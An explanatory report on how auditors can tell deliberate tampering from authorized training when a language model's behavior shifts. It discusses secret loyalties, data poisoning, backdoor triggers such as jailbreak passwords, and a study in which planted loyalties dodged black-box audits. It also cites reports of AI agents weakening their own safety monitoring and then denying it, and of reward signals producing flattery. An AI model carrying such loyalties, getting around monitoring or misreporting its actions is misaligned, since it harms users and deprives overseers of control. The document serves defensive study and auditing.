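# Telling Tampering from Legitimate Training Changes When a Language Model's Behavior Shifts

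## How training changes a model's behavior, and who could change it in secret

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers keep adjusting them long after the model's release. Each retraining changes what the model answers, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Most of these changes presumably come from ordinary engineering, but someone with access to the training could secretly add their own, and it would reach the public in the same release as the approved ones. Telling the two apart is a problem of attribution, which means working out where a change in behavior came from.

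Suppose a company releases a new version of its assistant. The old version refused 9 percent of a fixed set of borderline requests, and the new one refuses 4 percent. The new version also agrees more readily with users' mistaken claims and describes one cloud-computing firm more warmly than that firm's competitors. The release notes list a new reward model, which is a model that scores answers so that training can reinforce the higher-scoring ones. The training team thinks the reward model explains all three changes, but the security team has noticed that an engineer on the project used to work for the cloud firm. The company now has to determine whether the warmth came from the new reward model or from deliberate tampering.

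A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The reference model is the checkpoint before the change under investigation, and the updated model is the checkpoint after it. A behavioral shift is a difference between the two models, on a stated measure, that exceeds a stated threshold.

### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining on bulk text produces a model that can continue a document but has no consistent manner. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, gives the model a consistent manner, its refusals, and many of its skills. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training methods by what they teach: example answers teach form, preferences teach taste, and rewards that a program can check teach judgment.

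In the first stage, people or existing models write good responses to a wide range of prompts, and training on these examples makes the model more likely to produce similar responses. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one such stage in unusual detail. Its recipe (the full specification of a training run, down to code, settings and random seed) uses 9.01 million examples. Only the assistant's side of each conversation counts toward the training, which is 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens (word fragments) in the data.

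Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the better one. A reward model learns from such pairs to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of two points means about an 88 percent chance. Only the gap matters. The scores have no natural zero, and a reward model's raw number for a single answer therefore tells an auditor very little.

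In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The scorer can be a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a plain program that runs a test. How strongly the update pushes on an answer depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. A common method, GRPO, also divides this by the group's standard deviation. Chang and colleagues calculate that if one answer among 16 stands out from the rest by a full point, its advantage is +3.75, and if it stands out by a tenth of a point, its advantage is still +3.75. They were worried about noise from an unreliable judge, so they dropped the division in the stage where the judge was noisiest. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate bias. With the division in place,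 a reward model that gave one firm's name a tenth of a point extra would, among otherwise equal answers, push as hard as one that gave it a full point.

Much of the training text now comes from other models. About half of the 5.27 million example answers in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) are mathematics and code examples from two other companies' models, and for some prompts the model's own current checkpoint wrote ten candidate answers. Chang and colleagues used no teacher model, but several of the public datasets they used already contained answers from DeepSeek, Qwen and other models. A model can pick up habits from such answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a verbal tic that one reward signal had favored could spread further once model-written answers containing it went back into the example data. An auditor who finds a strange habit in a model may therefore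 have to look for its origin in another model's training.

Editing the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation, changes a model's behavior without any training and leaves the weights unchanged. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night as a stopgap and then needed about 24 hours to restore the older model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Such edits do not necessarily reach everyone. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page for its Claude models, updates to the prompt on the website and apps do not apply to customers who call the model through its programming interface. A doctored prompt could therefore make an assistant misbehave on the website, and neither an auditor who tested through the interface nor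 one who compared weights would find anything wrong.

### One release, many changes

Developers change several things at once because each training run and round of testing costs money and many teams produce improvements at the same time. This makes it harder to tell which change caused a shift in behavior. OpenAI says it ordinarily tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in a single updated model. The flattering update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

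That explanation is awkward for an auditor because, if several changes jointly caused the flattery, there may be no single change responsible, and removing any one of them might make the flattery go away. Even with the data, the code and the staff who made the changes, OpenAI said in its early assessment only that each change "may have played a part".

Benchmark scores from the Rufus-Air recipe show the same difficulty. The recipe has eight stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. The reasoning stage raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 5.3 points and lowered the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest by 2.8. The stage for coding agents raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 65.6 to 67.8. After two more stages, one for web search and one for the quality of open-ended answers, the finished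 model scored 65.6 again. Nobody ran the benchmark between those two stages, and Chang and colleagues say they cannot tell which of them lowered the score. Chance might also account for some of the drop. An early trial of the last stage, which aimed at concise, helpful and harmless replies, noticeably damaged coding, an ability that the stage's purpose gave no reason to check. The team responded by filtering the prompts.

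All of this happened in an open recipe whose makers were trying to document every step. An insider could easily hide an extra change among the many in a normal release.

### Secret loyalty

The model's praise for the cloud firm would be most alarming if it came from a secret loyalty, an intentionally implanted, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor is called the principal, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. The paper distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a directive in a company's published rules for its model, because customers and regulators can at least see an open loyalty and object to it. It also distinguishes secret loyalties from emergent misalignment, in which training produces bad behavior that nobody intended.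 A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives investigators a place to start.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations the loyalty operates in. The narrowest loyalties wait for a trigger that the attacker fixed in advance, such as a password, while with the broadest, the model continuously judges from context whether to act. Action breadth is the range of things the model then does, from one pre-specified act, such as inserting a known flaw into code, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal. The assistant in the invented case would have fairly broad activation, since it would act whenever the cloud firm came up, but its actions would be narrow, since it would do only one thing.

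Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, would probably count that as systematic bias, which they consider the least concerning way to subvert a model because evaluators can expose it by asking about the same subjects repeatedly. This seems right for detection, but it is much less reassuring for attribution, since a thousand warm answers about the cloud firm would establish the warmth without showing where it came from.

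Narrower loyalties may not show up in the scores. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to favor a particular politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved as normal assistants. The trained behavior appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 percent of those that did not, and at most 1 percent of those about another politician. On ordinary chats, the models' word probabilities barely differed from the originals' (a divergence below 0.006 nats per token, where zero means identical), so a benchmark of everyday requests would presumably not have detected the change.

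In the invented case, the drop in refusals and the flattery could be innocent side effects of the reward model, and the same weights could still contain a loyalty that none of the company's measures cover.

### Who could do it

Employees have the most direct route to changing a model in secret. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers handle the data, training code and weights, and attract less attention when they do than an executive would. Company insiders have already made simpler unapproved changes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized modification that bypassed its review process for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

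Executives are harder to guard against. They can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who would review the matter. An engineer who alters a dataset might leave a trace in an approval log that someone else controls, but a chief executive might control that log too.

Outside intruders include criminals and terrorists, but Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers. They argue that poisoning post-training data mostly requires inside access, because companies keep that data private, so a state would have to break into the network or recruit an employee. They allow one exception, in which attackers pose as users and give bad answers a thumbs-up, hoping the company trains on the ratings. Public data is a larger exception, so their argument looks sound for a company with private data but rather weak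 for a team that builds on public material. Every prompt and response in the Rufus-Air example data, for instance, came from 17 public datasets, which anyone upstream might have altered. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security analysis, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on someone else's machine.

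AI agents could also tamper with training. AI companies already use models to write code, and many aim to automate AI research with them, so a model with goals of its own would have many chances to interfere with its successor's training. People and agents could work together too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes an insider who uses a model without safeguards to plant a loyalty in later models.

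### What an auditor can see, and what an auditor must show

How far an investigation can get depends heavily on access. Three positions cover most cases.

An *outputs-only auditor*, such as a customer or an outside researcher, can only send prompts and read answers. This makes a narrow loyalty hard to detect. Lamerton and Roger tried five outputs-only techniques on their models and detected nothing, even when the auditor knew the condition that activated the behavior. Once the auditor knew the principal's name, direct questioning succeeded in 7 to 17 percent of attempts on models trained on undiluted poisoned data, and less often or never on models for which they had diluted that data with ordinary chats.

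A *two-checkpoint auditor* has the weights of both the reference model and the updated model. The auditor can compare the internals of the two checkpoints to find what training changed, which is called model diffing, but the weights contain no record of who changed them.

A *full-access auditor* has the training data, the logs and enough computing power to train the model again without a suspected ingredient. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a language model with access only to the data read samples of the training conversations and picked out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3 percent of the mix, though less precisely as the share fell. The poison in that experiment was rather blatant. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack whose poisoned examples get past a judge that has full details of how the attack works.

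Companies differ in how much of this access they could offer. Forethought's research note distinguishes companies that record all their training data in a tamper-proof way, companies that only audit the finished model, and companies that audit the model but cannot reliably stop someone from swapping it afterwards. In January 2026 the note's author suspected that the leading companies were all in the third group. If so, any auditor needs some assurance that the checkpoint they examine is the one the public is using.

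Whatever access the auditor has, they have three questions to answer, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model's behavior shifted. Measuring this is harder than it sounds. For example, the same Rufus-Air checkpoint scored 90.0 in one evaluation run and 88.3 in another on the same mathematics contest. The second is what caused the shift, which depends on what the model would have been like without a given change. The third is whether the cause was authorized, which depends on people and rules and can't be determined by measuring the model.

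In February 2025, users noticed that Grok was ignoring sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The cause was easy to find because users could read the system prompt, which contained the instruction to do so. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could see the shift and its cause, but only the company could say whether anyone had approved it.

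Conversely, records might show that an unapproved dataset entered a training run even though it had no effect on the behavior that prompted the investigation. In the invented case, the reward model and a person could both be responsible. If the auditor retrains with the old reward model and the warmth toward the cloud firm disappears, the training team was right about the cause. But somebody chose the preference pairs that the reward model learned from, and may have chosen them to produce that warmth.

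## What makes a change tampering: permission, secrecy and intent

An auditor deciding whether a change was authorized needs some account of which changes are wrongful. One such account is Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behavior. The idea comes from information security, where integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. It is one of the field's three standard goals, along with confidentiality and availability.

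Under this definition, a modification breaks integrity if it is either secret or unauthorized. It doesn't have to be both, and it doesn't have to be intentional, so accidents can count too. This breadth suits someone defending a model, who wants to keep out every kind of corruption. It suits an auditor less well, because an auditor's finding could end somebody's career and the definition doesn't distinguish a spy's backdoor from a trade secret or a bug.

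### Three properties that come apart

Nearly every commercial training change is secret from someone, since companies keep most of their post-training data private. Calling a change secret is therefore useful only if you specify whether it was kept from the approvers, colleagues, outside auditors or users.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows why it matters whom a change is hidden from. When the company released the model in June 2026, a safeguard detected requests about cutting-edge AI development and deliberately weakened the answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics called it "secret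 sabotage", and a day after the release Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026), was that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner. Anthropic had plainly approved and intended the change, and had hidden it only from affected users who hadn't read the system card.

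Nobody had approved Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk or Donald Trump, but anyone could read it. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee responsible had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin also took the episode as a success for open prompts, which is a little generous, since the prompt had already reached the public.

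Intent is harder to establish because a person can intend a change without intending its effect, and sometimes nobody intends either. OpenAI tries not to grade a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because enough of that pressure could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. It later found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have caused. A saboteur might have made the same change deliberately so that a model's later misbehavior would go unnoticed.

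Two cases involving a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator offer a closer comparison. Pliny publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get models to drop their safety rules. In an essay that preceded the longer report with Aarne, Banerjee says xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from the social network X that were full of this material, after which typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and knows of no evidence that Pliny planned it. But according to Banerjee and Aarne, Pliny deliberately did much the same thing to another model, DeepSeek R1, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Both models ended up with a way around their safety rules, but the cases differ in Pliny's intent.

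| Approved? | Hidden? | Effect intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Claude Fable 5 after the reversal: flagged requests go to an older model, and the user sees it happen |
| Yes | From most users | Yes | Claude Fable 5 at release: the same kind of request gets a quietly weakened answer |
| Yes | No | No | ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 |
| No | No | Yes | Grok's prompt, February 2025 |
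| No | From reviewers | Yes | Grok's prompt, May 2025, by xAI's account |
| No | Not at first; nobody knew | No | OpenAI's accidental grading of written reasoning |

An accidental change can become secret or intended after someone discovers it. Nobody can hide a change they don't know about, but if they discover it and keep quiet, they have made it secret. If they decide to leave it in because it is convenient, they have arguably made it intended.

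For attribution, a narrower definition works better than the one for integrity. *Tampering* is a deliberate change to a model, its data or its training that is hidden from the people entitled to approve it. A system prompt counts as part of the model here because users always encounter the two together. This definition excludes OpenAI's accident because it wasn't deliberate, the Fable safeguard because the company itself chose it, and the February prompt because it broke a rule openly.

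Tampering doesn't require a bad aim. An engineer who secretly adds an unapproved poetry dataset because the model writes embarrassing verse has still tampered with the model. Approval doesn't always rule out tampering either. If an approver signs off on "politeness data" that also contains examples praising the cloud firm, the person who prepared the data has hidden those examples from the approver.

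### Grok's prompt, May 2025

xAI's explanation for why Grok discussed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and television fits the definition of tampering. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that the prompt for the Grok bot that replies to posts on X was changed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to the statement, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

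The statement left out who made the change, how it got past review and what the new wording was. It didn't say outright that an employee was responsible, though the promise about employees implies it, and Newsday (2025) and other outlets reported it that way. VentureBeat said it was unclear whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or an experiment that went wrong.

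Critics had reasons to want more. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, pointed out that xAI was blaming a lone individual for the second time in a few months, and wondered whether publishing the prompts would be "transparency theater". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans and posted several more just after the incident. xAI was therefore explaining a matter in which its owner had an obvious interest, and it released nothing that an outsider could check. None of this shows that Musk or anyone senior wanted the change.

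The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested the chatbot with a photograph from a dog show and inferred a likely cause from its behavior. Chatbot answers normally vary, Golbeck told reporters, but these kept making nearly identical points whatever the question, so somebody had probably hard-coded the response and misjudged how often it would appear. This was good reasoning, and xAI's statement soon confirmed the main part of it. But the repetition couldn't show whether the change was permitted, because an approved instruction would have produced the same repetitive answers.

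Grok's explanations didn't help on that point either. When Fortune (2025) asked, the chatbot attributed its behavior to an instruction from "my creators at xAI". After the company's statement, it attributed it to a "rogue employee" who had acted without permission. A model can sometimes repeat what is in its prompt, so the first answer was weak evidence that an instruction existed. But a prompt would not normally record who had approved it, and the second answer may have only repeated the company's post.

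The record of the edit, the account that made it and the list of people who could bypass review could have settled the matter, and all of these existed or should have. DiResta asked for some of this as a general practice, including prompts with a version history, disclosure when a company adjusts a model by hand in response to the news or an executive's wishes, and audit trails for outputs. Published prompts cover only part of that list, and xAI's openness about them was soon incomplete. In July 2025, Gruber (2025) passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on a $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its prompt.

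### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Two months after the South Africa incident, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. The visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the conflict and a remark that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". The model then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

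Grok 4's undisclosed habit of consulting Musk's views before taking political positions resembles a secret loyalty, but a secret loyalty has to be intentional, and Willison doubted that this habit was. The system prompt, which Grok 4 readily repeated, didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long comparison of arguments that didn't defer to Musk. Willison guessed that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's view when asked for its own. The computer scientist Talia Ringer similarly suggested to the Daily Herald that the model may have taken a question about what "you" think as a question about what xAI or its leadership thinks.

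xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to "align itself with the company". The company added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok.

The innocent explanation is plausible, and the experiment with the wording supports it, but it is incomplete. The text of the prompt makes it unlikely that an instruction there caused the behavior. However, training examples in which the model defers to its owner could produce the same searches, the same reasoning and perhaps the same sensitivity to the word "you". xAI described how the model arrived at its answers, but not which training had made it reason that way. It had also published no system card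 for Grok 4 at launch. The fix only added a line to the prompt, so it did not change the weights or any tendency they contained.

### An executive who can approve anything

A writer for Rolling Stone asked Grok whether the rogue employee of May 2025 was Musk. Grok's reply was that this was unlikely, since Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The reply is no evidence of who made the change, but it illustrates a real difficulty in defining authorization when the person making a change may also run the company.

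Suppose the chief executive of an AI company approves a dataset that teaches the assistant to steer government users toward policies that would enrich the chief executive. The company's rules allow the chief executive to approve any training data. The change request describes the dataset as an improvement to "tone on business topics", and only the chief executive and one loyal engineer know its real purpose.

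On a formal reading, the company authorized this change, because the one person whose approval the rules required gave it, knowing exactly what the data would do. Nobody hid anything from that person, so by this reading the change isn't tampering, even though it clearly produced a secret loyalty.

On the other reading, the company gave its chief executive authority to use on the company's behalf. Organizations commonly expect someone with a private stake in a decision to disclose it and let others decide. If that holds here, the change was tampering, because the chief executive hid the dataset from the people entitled to approve it, who were the board or at least colleagues without a stake.

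The second reading seems better, since otherwise the people with the most power over a model could never tamper with it. But it requires the auditor to name somebody else who was entitled to decide, and in a company that its founder fully controls, there may be no such person. The auditor then has to object to secrecy toward customers, regulators and the public, which the words "secret or" in Banerjee and Aarne's definition allow.

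Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks and social media platforms already impose their owners' views to some extent, and that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is blurred. One rough test is whether the company could publish the instruction. It could include "our assistant supports free trade" in its public rules, even if it lost some customers, but an instruction that an executive would have to keep secret is probably not an editorial standard. The line may be no clearer in American law. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately have.

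AI agents raise a different problem, how far a permission extends. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Someone who tells an agent to finish a task has not approved everything that would help to finish it. Whoever gave these instructions had presumably not decided to weaken the monitoring, so the agents did not have permission to do it. An auditor can establish what the instruction was, what the agent changed and what it reported afterwards without settling the harder question of whether an agent can intend to deceive.

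### Why the weights cannot show permission

In all of these cases, the evidence about permission lies outside the model. A four-step argument shows that this does not depend on the choice of examples.

1. Authorization is a fact about decisions. A change is authorized if someone entitled to approve it knew what it was and agreed to it.
2. Approval is not an input to training. The weights depend on the starting checkpoint, the recipe and small numerical accidents in the hardware.
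3. Two histories can therefore differ in their decisions and still produce identical weights. Imagine one training run and two versions of the afternoon before it. In one version, the head of post-training reads a new dataset and signs the request. In the other, an engineer adds the same dataset without telling anyone. The same run then starts, with the same data in the same order and the same seed, and every number in the finished model is the same.
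4. The result of any test of weights or behavior depends only on the weights, the test itself and chance. Identical weights give every possible result with the same probability.

Tests of a model's weights or behavior therefore cannot, by themselves, establish whether a change was authorized. Better interpretability would not help, because an authorized change and an unauthorized one can produce the same weights, and even a complete understanding of what those weights do would not show which change produced them.

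Real histories rarely match as neatly as the third step assumes. Large training runs seldom reproduce exactly, but that doesn't matter here, since the same hardware accidents could happen in both versions of the afternoon. A better objection is that an engineer with something to hide would probably disguise or dilute the data, which could leave a trace. But people with permission may disguise data too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, and those companies would disguise their data as carefully as any attacker. A trace of disguise would therefore suggest that somebody wanted to escape detection, but not whether they had permission to try.

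### Contents that nobody would approve

Although the argument rules out proof, a model's behavior can still justify strong suspicion. If an auditor finds that an assistant gives full control of a customer's servers to anyone who types a certain password, the auditor has good reason to suspect that the change was not approved, because surely nobody would openly approve it for release.

This objection is largely right, and the likelihood ratio shows how far it goes. The ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if there was tampering than if there was not:

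P(content | tampering) / P(content | no tampering).

The identical-weights argument shows only that a legitimate change could have produced the same content, so the probability of that content given a legitimate change is above zero. That probability might still be tiny, which would make the likelihood ratio in favor of tampering enormous. An auditor can find the content in the weights, but estimating this probability requires knowing how often companies approve such changes.

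Auditors can be wrong about what a company would approve. Before June 2026, an auditor who found a leading model secretly giving worse answers to AI researchers might well have reported sabotage, reasoning that no company would approve such a thing. But Anthropic had approved it and disclosed it in the system card. Lamerton and Roger's models, which encouraged extremists to act on a politician's behalf, were also authorized, because the purpose of the experiment was to plant that loyalty. Using the same weights in a product would be a scandal, so an auditor who argues that nobody would approve a behavior has to consider what the model is meant to be used for.

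Grok 4 shows a larger gap. The denominator includes content that arises without anyone deciding on it, as well as content that somebody openly approved. As an invented example, suppose certain content would appear in 20 of every 1,000 tampered models, and companies would openly approve it in only 0.01 of every 1,000 untampered ones. The ratio is 2,000, which looks like strong evidence of tampering. If the same content also arises by accident in 4 of every 1,000 untampered models, the ratio falls to about 5.

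Deference to a chatbot's owner can easily arise by accident, because the model's training data contains a great deal about who owns it. The embarrassment xAI would have faced in publicly approving Grok 4's searches for its owner's opinions is therefore weak evidence that someone planted them. If Grok 4 had searched for the opinions of a mid-sized cloud firm's chief executive instead, the behavior would have been far more suspicious, because an innocent explanation would have been much harder to find. A password that unlocks a customer's servers is more suspicious still, though Pliny's accidental trigger in Grok 4 is a reason not to rule out an accident too quickly even there.

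With the executive's dataset, the suspicion is correct, since somebody did plant the content and hide it. But an auditor who assumes that nobody would approve such content will look for a rogue engineer, find a valid signature in the approval log, and may well clear the dataset. The objection depends on the word "openly". If nobody would openly approve the content, somebody would want to hide it, so the content is evidence of secrecy. It is much weaker evidence that permission was missing, especially at a company where one person can grant it alone.

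### Evidence for each property

To determine whether a change was permitted, an auditor needs to know who was entitled to approve it when it was made, what that person saw, and whether what they saw matches what ran. An approval log can provide much of this evidence if no suspect could have edited it, but it cannot rule out that the approver had a private stake in the decision. To check for one, the auditor needs disclosures of financial interests and someone outside the approver's control to read them.

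To check for secrecy, investigators can compare the change with what each audience was told about it. The change request, the release notes, the system card and the answers given to outside evaluators may all describe it differently, and the pattern of omissions can show whom someone meant to hide it from. Tests of the model help here because they show what there was to disclose. If tests show that the assistant favors the cloud firm but the change request mentions only tone, the request was incomplete, whether or not its author knew.

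Proving intent requires evidence of what a person knew and wanted, such as messages, earlier drafts of the data, or attempts to get around a filter. Intent is usually the hardest of the three to prove, and a company may have to prove it in court, as ByteDance found after it accused an intern of sabotaging its training runs. Retraining can show whether the suspected data produces the effect, but the data's author may not have foreseen that effect. In the case of the assistant that praised the cloud firm, the most telling evidence might be a set of test prompts. If the engineer had written them to measure the model's warmth toward that firm weeks before anyone else noticed it, they would be hard to explain innocently.

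## Innocent changes that look like tampering

An auditor who suspects tampering can usually point to a feature of the shift that looks planned. The model might misbehave only when a certain topic comes up, keep an odd habit through several releases, or favor one company over its competitors. The strength of such a feature as evidence depends on how often authorized training produces it by accident, which is part of the denominator of the likelihood ratio. We can't estimate that rate from known accidents, because people mostly write up the strange ones, but the known accidents include many of the features an auditor would expect from an implant.

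### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in how it spoke to them, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

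The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI investigated the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained part of this. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying it.

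OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared how the reward signals had scored answers with a creature word and answers without one. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of this bonus. It may have been small, since some training methods change a model as much for a difference of a tenth of a point as for a full point.

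The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings during training. It wrote that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The hedge is appropriate, because a common cause could have raised both rates and OpenAI describes no training run without the reward. The fix won't settle the question either, because it combined removing the reward with filtering creature words out of the training data.

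OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026 and never launched GPT-5.5 with it, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, and its example answers contained many goblins and gremlins. A further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI attributes the pattern to a feedback loop in which the reward favored playful answers, some of those answers contained creatures, and some of them later became training examples. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

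The cause of a behavior shift can lie in an ancestor of the reference model. The goblin habit began with a reward that shaped earlier models, so an auditor who listed the differences between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would probably have missed the cause. The listed change most clearly connected to goblins was the retirement of Nerdy, which should have reduced them.

The investigation also depended on access to the reward scores, the answers written during training and the example data, which were all inside the company. An outside auditor could have counted mentions of goblins and, by switching personalities, found that the Nerdy personality produced most of them. Without the internal data, though, the auditor would probably have blamed the Nerdy prompt, a reasonable but incomplete explanation.

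Suppose the model had overused the name of the cloud firm instead of the word "goblin". A reward built for another purpose gives higher scores to outputs containing the name in three quarters of the datasets. The name clusters in a mode that few people use, spreads to the others and becomes more common after the model's developer retires that mode. Staff then add an instruction telling the model not to mention the name. Most investigators would suspect an implant, though every step matches the goblin case. The difference is that the cloud firm would benefit from the mentions. That is a reason to look harder for a culprit, but it isn't evidence of how the habit spread.

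### A flattering update that passed its checks

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. The company's May 2 postmortem was much more specific.

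OpenAI thought the new reward from users' clicks, one of several changes in the update, had probably amplified the flattery, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The automated evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI didn't announce the update proactively, and it later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

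OpenAI's explanation is that it expected a fairly subtle update, but someone who read only that sequence of events might suspect a cover-up, since the company overruled uneasy experts and then released the model with little notice. The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model on, so flattery would have improved the result.

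OpenAI does not describe a training run that left out one of the changes, so its account of how they combined is a well-informed guess. Attackers posing as users could have pushed the model in the same direction by giving flattering answers a thumbs-up. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but if they had, the finished model might have looked much the same.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An auditor would expect this behavior from an implant with a trigger, although the difference is between prompts, not between two checkpoints.

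CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 variants of the system prompt, which specified who the code was for and sometimes where they were. It sent each combination to DeepSeek-R1 five times, which gave 250 answers per variant. A language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded. With no trigger words in the prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent were.

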